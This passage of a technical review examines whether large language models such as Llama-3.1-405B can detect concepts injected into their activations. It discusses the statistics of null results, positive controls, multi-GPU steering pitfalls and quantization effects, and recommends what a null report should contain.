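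Even the difference between Qwen's answers about itself and about another model depended partly on prompt length. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took the large gap at early layers as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own states, but the question about another model came in a much longer prompt. When they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, its detection rate at early layers also dropped. With short prompts for both questions, Qwen still often reported injections in itself more than in the other model, but they no longer rely much on this result.

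### Entropy and leakage

Another LessWrong post, *Introspection or entropy?* (2026), gives the fullest sceptical account. It reports the experiment on 14 open models, including a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, and explains the successes in two steps. First, steering makes the model less certain of its answers, which raises the *entropy* of its output, meaning that the probability spreads over more options. The model's "no" becomes less confident and sometimes changes to "yes". Second, once the model has written "Yes, I detect an injected thought about", the steering is still on and makes the injected word a likely continuation. The post calls this second step *concept leakage*.

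Counting yes answers can hide the fact that steering also pushes the model toward yes on an unrelated question. Let $D$ be the model's raw score for "yes" minus that for "no". If these are the only two answers, the probability of yes is $1/(1+e^{-D})$. Suppose $D$ is −5 for the question about injected thoughts and −10 for "Is the Earth flat?", and steering adds 4 to both. The probability of yes rises from 0.7% to 27% on the first question and from 0.005% to 0.25% on the second. An experimenter who counts answers would find a large effect on the first question and none on the second, although steering raised $D$ by the same amount on both.

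The author therefore compared the shifts in $D$:

$$S = \left(D^{\text{steered}}_{\text{injection}} - D^{\text{normal}}_{\text{injection}}\right) - \left(D^{\text{steered}}_{\text{factual}} - D^{\text{normal}}_{\text{factual}}\right)$$

A positive $S$ means that steering affects answers to the question about injection more than answers to factual questions. The average over all models was 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to 0.163. But individual models ranged from +4.14 for a 1.7B Qwen model to −2.83 for a 32B one, so the near-zero average is weak evidence about any one model.

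Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found a clearer case in Llama-3.1-8B. Across 40 combinations of layer and injection strength, injecting a concept shifted the model's answers towards yes almost identically for the question about injection and for factual questions (correlation 0.999). A general shift towards yes therefore seems to fully explain the apparent detection in that model.

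The sceptical post also includes a *mismatch test*, in which the author injected one concept, such as "masquerades", and asked whether the model detected a thought about another, such as "oceans". A model that could identify the injected concept should have leaned less towards yes than when the two matched. No model showed a significant difference, which is strong evidence that these models don't detect specific concepts. The result is still consistent with Lederman and Mahowald's account, because a model that detects only that something is unusual would behave the same way.

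### Turning the steering off before the question

One way to prevent leakage is to stop steering before the model answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an earlier part of the conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. They then turned the steering off and asked the model about an injection. Its attention heads could still use the keys and values stored for the earlier tokens. Because the text was the same with and without steering, any effect on the answer had to come through those keys and values.

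With a plain prompt, injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, injection raised that probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. On questions with obvious answers, injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points. Random noise of the same size as the concept vectors had almost no effect, which is evidence against the idea that any disturbance makes the model less certain.

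The model could also often pick the injected concept from a list of nine. It almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". In a comment under the sceptical post, one of the researchers pointed out that leakage can't explain the correct answers, because no steering vector is active when the model answers. Lederman and Mahowald partly answer this by suggesting that the stored keys and values may still make the concept's name more likely, so the model could name it without detecting the injection.

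This version of the experiment also has problems. The model's answers to questions it tends to get wrong, such as the one about snakes' eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts they shifted more than its answers to the question about injection. In Llama-3.3-70B, the helpful document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected by chance.

Another approach is to ask a question that a model can't answer correctly just by leaning towards yes. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama-3.1-8B which one it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. It could do both only when the injection was in the early layers. A commenter on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, also on LessWrong,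 describes a similar test with five sentences in which accuracy rose with model size. So a model can process information about an injection even if its yes-or-no answers are uninformative, as they appear to be in the 8B model. Researchers could run the ten-sentence test on Llama-3.1-405B with little change, since it requires only an injection at chosen tokens and the model's scores for ten numbers.

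### An injection, or just something odd?

A model that detects a disturbance might still not distinguish an injection from an unusual prompt. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced the original pattern, with few false reports in ordinary control trials, but they often reported an injection in the added trials.

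When Singh and colleagues offered "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, Llama-3.1-70B performed close to chance and mostly answered that a concept had been injected. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular. This fits content-agnostic detection, but the model also seems unable to distinguish an irregularity in its activations from one in the text.

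In Lederman and Mahowald's trials, replacing "Ok" with "Bread" in the conversation didn't lead Llama-3.1-405B to make any false reports. But one odd word is much less strange than an instruction to be obsessed with something, and nobody seems to have tried such an instruction on a model of that size.

Singh and colleagues apply a strict test for introspection, requiring evidence that the model represents facts *about* its own representations, such as "something has changed my normal state". A simple rule that triggers a report whenever the activations are unusually large would also detect injections, without representing any such fact. Lindsey accepts that the original experiment provides only indirect evidence on whether the model represents these facts.

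### A signal that fades before the answer

A model may also register an injection and still answer no. Researchers look for such hidden signals with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final step to the residual stream at an earlier layer:

$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

$W_U$ is the matrix that turns the last layer's output into a score for each possible next token. Applying it to the output of an earlier layer $\ell$ roughly indicates what the model would answer if it stopped there.

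Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell steeply in the last two or three layers. They saw a similar late drop in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

Lederman and Mahowald found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B. They measured the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" at each layer in trials where the model had coherently denied an injection. In the middle layers of both Llama and Qwen3-235B, this ratio was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in trials without an injection. It then dropped in the late layers, before the model answered. On the plain factual questions, injection mostly left the ratio unchanged or lowered it. This is evidence against the entropy account at 405B, because if steering only weakened every confident "no", the ratio should have risen on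 those questions too.

The higher ratio in the middle layers isn't conclusive evidence of hidden detection. The comparison used factual questions, not the question about another model, to which the steered models had often answered yes. A tendency to answer yes to that kind of question could also raise the ratio.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found a possible cause of the suppression in Gemma 3 27B. Certain features in the model's later MLP blocks, called *gates*, promote the answer "No" by default. Earlier features, called *evidence carriers*, become active after an injection and reduce the gates' activity. When the researchers held the most important gates at their normal values during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

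This circuit would also explain how a model can detect an injection without identifying the concept. Suppose a gate starts at 10 and each active carrier lowers it by 1. If "bread" activates eight carriers and "justice" activates eight different ones, the gate falls to 2 in both cases. The model stops answering no, but the gate's value doesn't show which concept was injected. Consistent with this, naming the concept in Gemma relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

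Macar and colleagues also made the model report injections more often. Removing its refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false reports from 0% to 7.3%. Refusal may interfere because post-training often teaches models to deny having thoughts. They also trained a single vector and added it to the model throughout, which raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts the vector hadn't been trained on, with no false reports. The activations evidently contained information about the injections that the model seldom used in its answers.

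Their training experiments suggest that detection doesn't require Anthropic's own post-training methods. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have released versions from each stage of training, neither the base model nor the version trained to imitate good answers could tell injection trials from control trials. The ability appeared after *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Macar and colleagues got the same effect by applying DPO themselves, and no particular topic in the training data was necessary. Lindsey advised on this work, so it isn't independent of the original study. Meta also used DPO for Llama 3.1, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

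OLMo still detected injections far less often than Opus, and named them correctly even less often, so Anthropic's training could well make the ability stronger or the reports more frequent. Nobody seems to have looked for gates in Llama-3.1-405B. Removing its refusal direction and repeating the LessWrong experiment would test whether the model's denials hide a signal, provided the control trials were repeated too.

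## How much does a failed replication on a 400B-class model show?

The failed attempt to replicate concept injection on Llama-3.1-405B is good evidence about two concepts injected late in the model, but weak evidence about other concepts or earlier layers. When an experiment doesn't find the effect it looks for (a *null result*), how much that shows depends on the experiment's *power*, the chance that it would have detected the effect if the effect existed.

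### Four hundred trials, two concepts

If every trial succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of no successes in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 400 trials, the bound is 0.75%. (Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.) Claude Opus succeeded about 20% of the time, so on this reading Llama's success rate is far lower.

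The 400 trials in *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* weren't independent. They covered two concepts, five strengths and two prompts, with 20 trials for each combination. Those 20 trials share a vector, a strength and a prompt, so they differ only in the words the model samples. If Llama can't detect "love", 200 trials with "love" provide very little evidence about whether it can detect "bread".

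A standard correction replaces the number of trials with an effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of trials per concept (200) and $\rho$ is the correlation between trials that share a concept. The bounds below are rough, but they show how quickly the evidence shrinks.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Effective trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0.75% |
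| 0.1 | 19 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 53% |
| 1 | 2 | 78% |

Nobody can estimate $\rho$ from this experiment, because all 400 outcomes were the same.

The original result doesn't settle it either. Lindsey got the 20% figure from 50 words. If Opus detects every concept a fifth of the time, 20 trials at a suitable strength would miss the effect only 1.2% of the time. If it instead always detects a fifth of the concepts and never detects the rest, two concepts picked at random would both be undetectable 64% of the time, however many trials one ran. The truth is probably in between, since Lindsey found that the best strength varied by concept and that abstract nouns worked better than other categories.

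The null result is slightly stronger evidence because the LessWrong author didn't pick the concepts at random. "All caps" is one of Lindsey's hand-chosen demonstrations, and "love" is the kind of abstract, emotional concept that Claude tended to detect. But neither is among the 50 words that the 20% figure is based on.

If the same 400 trials had covered 400 concepts, with one trial each at the same layer and strength, the 0.75% bound would have been valid for the average concept. Even 59 concepts with one trial each would have given a bound below 5%.

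### The two Llama studies at the same depth

Lederman and Mahowald also injected concepts at layer 80, close to the null study's main layer, 84. There, Llama named the concept in 0.7% of coherent responses. At that rate, 400 coherent responses would include 2.8 successes on average, with a 6% chance of none. But many of the null study's 400 responses were incoherent. If only 100 were coherent, the chance of no successes is about 50%.

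Unsuitable strengths may reduce the number of useful trials further. Lederman and Mahowald's Llama lost almost all coherence at strength 11, and the LessWrong author saw the text for "all caps" break down at about the same number. If the two scales are similar, three of the author's five strengths (12, 15 and 18) were too high. Strength 5 was probably too low, because Lederman and Mahowald got little detection below 7. That would leave only the 80 trials at strength 10, with 0.6 successes expected and a 57% chance of seeing none. The post doesn't give the number of trials in its finer search around the breakdown point.

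As far as anyone can tell, the two studies agree at this depth. The apparent conflict comes from earlier layers, and the null study never injected anything before layer 70. At layer 30, Llama named the concept in 12.9% of coherent responses. At that rate, even 20 coherent, independent trials would have had a 94% chance of at least one success.

The comparison is rough because the studies differ in several other ways:

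| | LessWrong study | Lederman and Mahowald |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | "love" and "all caps" | 821, including neither of these |
| Prompts | Lindsey's and one other | Lindsey's |
| Responses counted | All | Coherent ones only |
| Success | All four of Lindsey's criteria | Names the concept or a related one |
| Grader | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude 3 Haiku |
| Precision | FP8 | Not stated |

The difference in scoring makes 2.8 expected successes too high, if anything, because some of Lederman and Mahowald's successes would fail the stricter test.

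The 0.7% figure is also less precise than it looks. Each layer had 3,284 trials, but Lederman and Mahowald required only 5% of responses to be coherent. A rate of 0.7% among coherent responses could mean between about one and 23 successes, depending on how many responses were coherent.

The similar breakdown point is only a hint that the strengths are comparable. Lederman and Mahowald multiply the raw difference between two sets of activations, and the length of that difference varies by concept. The LessWrong author doesn't explain in the post how they scaled the vectors, but has released the code and the graded responses, so someone could check the scaling and grade both sets of responses by the same rules.

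### Positive controls

A *positive control* is a test of an effect already known to be present. If the experiment fails to detect that effect too, the set-up is at fault.

*Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) shows how an effect can seem absent because the test can't detect it. Bhandari and Wade first used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to measure how much steering damages a model's general ability. Accuracy stayed flat at every steering strength, but they were steering only the last token. The model answers an MMLU question in a single step, so each answer received only one small edit. When they steered every token as a positive control, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. They concluded that the original test couldn't detect the damage and switched to math problems with written-out solutions, where the steering acts on each new token.

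The null study on Llama contains a partial positive control. At high strengths the model wrote "caps" over and over, so the injection reached it. This rules out a complete failure of the software, but it doesn't show that the experiment could have recorded a successful report. A better control would run the same code and grader on a case where other researchers have found that a model detects the injection, such as Llama itself at layer 30.

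Positive controls also exist for methods that search for circuits. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model to contain a circuit they had specified in advance. If a method can't find that circuit, its failure to find a circuit in another model is weak evidence that the circuit is absent.

### How an experiment can miss a real effect

Each common cause of a false null has its own check:

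| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Wrong layer or strength | Search over both, and express strength relative to the activations |
| Too few concepts | Test more concepts with fewer repeats of each |
| Unhelpful prompt | Try a prompt that worked in another model |
| Strict threshold | Also record the probability of each answer |
| Quantization | Repeat a known effect at both precisions |
| Error in the editing software | Read the activations back after the edit |
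| Model can't do the task | Measure its accuracy without any edit |

The right steering strength varies across Bhandari and Wade's four models. The third column gives the highest strength at which a vector of length 1 still cleanly steered each model towards longer answers.

| Model | Average length of activations | Highest clean strength | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 8 | 0.85 |
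| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | 4 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267.1 | 40 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403.3 | 200 | 0.50 |

A strength of 8 would hardly affect Gemma, and a strength of 200 would destroy Llama's output. Dividing the strength by the length of the activations reduces the spread from fiftyfold to about sixfold, so the ratio is a sensible starting point for a search, which is still necessary.

Lindsey injected thoughts into Claude Opus 4.1 and asked, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining that a researcher might do this. Only 2 of 50 responses suggested any awareness of the injection, compared with about 20% under the full prompt, which included the explanation. A researcher who used only the short question might have reported a null result on a model that has the effect.

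Someone counting sampled answers would need about 39,000 per condition to reliably detect the rise from 0.2% to 0.3% in "yes" answers that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found with a plain prompt. Reading the probabilities directly takes far fewer runs, but a small shift can come from a general tendency to say yes, so this method needs control questions even more than counting answers does.

Mueller and colleagues advise that a model should generally be able to do a task before researchers analyse how it does it. GPT-2 Small, which early interpretability research often studied, got 0% on their two-number addition problems, while Llama-3.1-8B got 96%. Failing to find an addition circuit in GPT-2 Small would therefore be no evidence about how models add. The same problem arises with larger models on harder tasks. Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, couldn't consistently solve the belief stories with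 three characters who could see one another.

### Editing a model split across GPUs

The study with the null result used *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin that reads and edits the residual stream in very large models. Running such models across several chips can cause mistakes that don't arise on a single chip.

When eight GPUs share each layer, every GPU usually holds a full copy of the residual stream but only an eighth of the attention heads and MLP units. The software has to add the steering vector to all eight copies. If the vector reaches only one copy, about seven-eighths of the next layer receives unsteered activations, and the effect is much too weak. If the code instead adds the vector to each GPU's partial result before the GPUs sum them, the steering is eight times as strong as intended.

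The serving software also processes tokens from many requests together, so *vLLM-Lens* has to work out which tokens belong to the requests being steered and steer only those. An error there could steer a control trial or leave an injection trial unsteered.

Nobody has reported such an error in the null study. A researcher can test for one by saving the residual stream with and without the edit and checking that the difference at the chosen layer is exactly $\alpha v$. Setting the strength to zero should leave the output unchanged. A small model should also give nearly the same results on one GPU as on several.

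Checks like these don't take long. In the developers' benchmark, three lie-detection probes ran on 371 samples in under five minutes on DeepSeek-V3.2 and on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, using four machines for each model.

### Does 8-bit precision hide effects?

The null study ran Llama in a format called "FP8 dynamic", which means that the model rounds both its weights and the activations that enter each large matrix multiplication. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a different model, describes a typical version. Each number $v$ becomes a scale times an 8-bit value:

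$$v \approx s\,q$$

The weights have fixed scales, but the model recomputes the activation scale for every token at every quantized layer. The largest value the 8-bit format can hold is 448, so if the largest activation at some token is 896, the scale is 2. An activation of 34.6 is then divided by 2 to give 17.3 and rounded to 18, the nearest available value, so the layer computes with 36 instead of 34.6.

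An error of 4% is large for one number, but a direction depends on thousands of numbers, and rounding errors can be positive or negative. If the errors were independent, rounding a 16,384-dimensional activation once would keep its cosine similarity to the original above 0.999. The errors could still build up over 126 layers, so an experiment is still needed.

The experiments so far are mostly reassuring, though they use small models. Bhandari and Wade computed steering vectors separately at each precision in their four models. The INT8 vectors had cosine similarities of 0.989 to 0.998 with the 16-bit ones, and vectors from NF4, a 4-bit format, had similarities of 0.945 to 0.990. Steering sentiment at INT8 also reduced the models' general ability about as much as steering at 16 bits did. That comparison was inconclusive for NF4.

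In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) steered two 2-billion-parameter models away from toxic text and found that the effect survived both INT8 and NF4 quantization. Vectors fitted at full precision also transferred to the NF4 models without a significant loss. This matters for 400B-class models because a researcher might fit a vector at one precision and apply it at another.

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, tested models of up to 7 billion parameters and usually saw accuracy drop by 1–4%, but 8-bit Phi-2 lost 17% on classifying film reviews. On another task, the number of neurons that contributed strongly to Phi-2's answers rose from 966 to 1,154. Quantization therefore seems more likely to undermine claims about individual neurons than claims about directions.

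General measures of quality can also miss damage to a particular mechanism. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, understated what models lost when their activations were rounded to 4 bits. In one test on a retrieval task, with the relevant attention heads strengthened in both models, accuracy was 52% with 4-bit activations and 61% at full precision.

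At 405B, the belief-tracking experiments worked at INT8 and the lie probe worked with 4-bit weights, so FP8 is an unlikely explanation for the null result on concept injection. But none of these studies tested FP8 activations, and Bhandari and Wade deliberately left out activation rounding. Running a known case of concept injection on a 70B model at both 16-bit and FP8 precision would test whether FP8 disrupts it and would take fairly little compute.

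### A failed probe, a failed edit and a failed removal

Probing, steering and ablation ask different questions, so their failures support different conclusions.

| What failed | What the failure supports | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe | This kind of classifier, with this training data, can't read the property at this layer and token | The information is elsewhere, or is there in another form |
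| Steering | This vector, at this layer and strength, doesn't produce the behaviour | The model represents the concept, but along another direction |
| Ablation | The model can produce the answer without this component | The component normally contributes, and others compensate |

Suppose a truth probe trained on city sentences fails on arithmetic in Llama-3.1-405B. If a probe trained directly on arithmetic succeeds, the failure only counts against the claim that the two topics share a truth direction, as with counting in smaller models. The null result is much stronger if the arithmetic probe also fails while a probe for something obvious, such as the language of the text, works at the same token. Even then, the result applies only to linear probes at that position.

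A steering failure is usually harder to interpret, because the problem could be the vector, the layer, the strength or the prompt. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on autoencoder features with Llama-3.1-8B. They could steer the model with some features, but success was sensitive to layer, strength and context, so a failure at a single setting is weak evidence against the original finding.

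When ablating a component doesn't change the model's answer, the main worry is self-repair, in which other components compensate for the missing one. Ablating a group of components at once can help expose this. The unchanged answer is still good evidence that the component isn't *necessary* for that prompt, which is sometimes the only claim being tested.

### The same scrutiny for positive results

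A positive result is also weaker with few control trials, as a null result is with few concepts. Llama-3.1-405B made no false reports in Lederman and Mahowald's 50 control trials, but by the formula above, that is compatible with a true false-report rate of up to 5.8%. At layer 70, the model reported an injection in 4.3% of coherent injection trials. If its false-report rate were also 4.3%, 50 control trials would produce no false reports 11% of the time, so the controls alone can't establish detection at that layer. At layer 30, the detection rate was 31.7%, which is too high for chance to be a plausible explanation.

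Choosing the best setting after seeing the results also exaggerates an effect. If a researcher tests 20 combinations of layer and strength with 50 trials each, and the true success rate is 5% for all of them, the best combination will show a rate of about 11% on average. Choosing the setting on one set of concepts and measuring the effect on another avoids this problem. The 20% that Lindsey reports for Opus is the rate at the best layer and strength, so it may be somewhat too high. But the same layer also worked best in a separate experiment on Opus 4.1, which makes pure luck unlikely.

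A large sample doesn't correct a biased measure. Llama also answered yes to questions about an injection into *another* model, so the 3,284 trials per layer may be giving a precise estimate of its tendency to say yes.

Graders cause errors in both directions. Bhandari and Wade found that their software had failed to recognise some correct answers to the mathematics problems. Rescoring, which was possible only because they had kept every response, changed 1,644 scores and showed that one run that had seemed to fail was fine.

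### Null results that nobody publishes

Suppose 20 teams test an effect that doesn't exist, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one team gets a false positive is 64%. If the other teams publish nothing, readers see only the positive results.

Failed replications on 400B-class models may be especially likely to go unpublished, because a convincing null result is expensive to produce and a team can easily blame its software and move on. We can't know how many unpublished attempts exist, so the absence of published tests of, say, function vectors on Llama-3.1-405B could mean that nobody has tried or that someone tried and gave up.

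This is a good reason to value the LessWrong post despite its limits. Organised replication efforts could produce more such reports. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* came from one, the Second Look Fellowship. It repeats another of Lindsey's experiments, which compares how strongly a model represents a word when told to think about it and when told not to. The difference appeared even in models of a billion parameters or fewer, with no trend by size. The replicators suspect that it comes from a simple attention mechanism rather than metacognition, so a *successful* replication can also weaken the original interpretation.

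### What a null report should contain

A researcher should decide before the experiment what would count as "no effect". Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough to show this, because a small, noisy experiment will usually fail to find one. Bhandari and Wade set a margin of 3 percentage points in advance and called two conditions equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval lay inside it. The interval for INT8 ran from −2.6 to +0.7 points, which met their criterion. The interval for NF4 ran from −6.7 to +3.3 points, so they called that comparison inconclusive. Their power analysis had shown that testing a single model would almost never produce a clear result, so they planned to pool several.

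For a 400B-class model, a useful null report would include:

- the exact claim and the smallest effect that would matter, both fixed in advance
- the result of a positive control from the same set-up
- the model version, numerical precision and software, with evidence that the edit reached the intended activations
- every layer, token position and strength tested, including pilot runs, with the share of coherent responses at each
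- the number of separate concepts or prompts, and an upper bound that allows for repeated trials
- a graded measure, such as the probability of each answer, alongside the strict one
- the code and all responses, with a sample graded by hand

A concept-injection test with a positive control on Llama-3.1-405B needn't take much more work than the original null study. A researcher could take 60 of Lederman and Mahowald's concepts and inject each one once at layers 30 and 84, at strengths 7, 8, 9 and 10, for a total of 480 trials. Successes at layer 30 would serve as the positive control, so a failure at layer 84 would be evidence about that layer. If injection failed at both layers, the first things to check would be the precision, the software and the grader.
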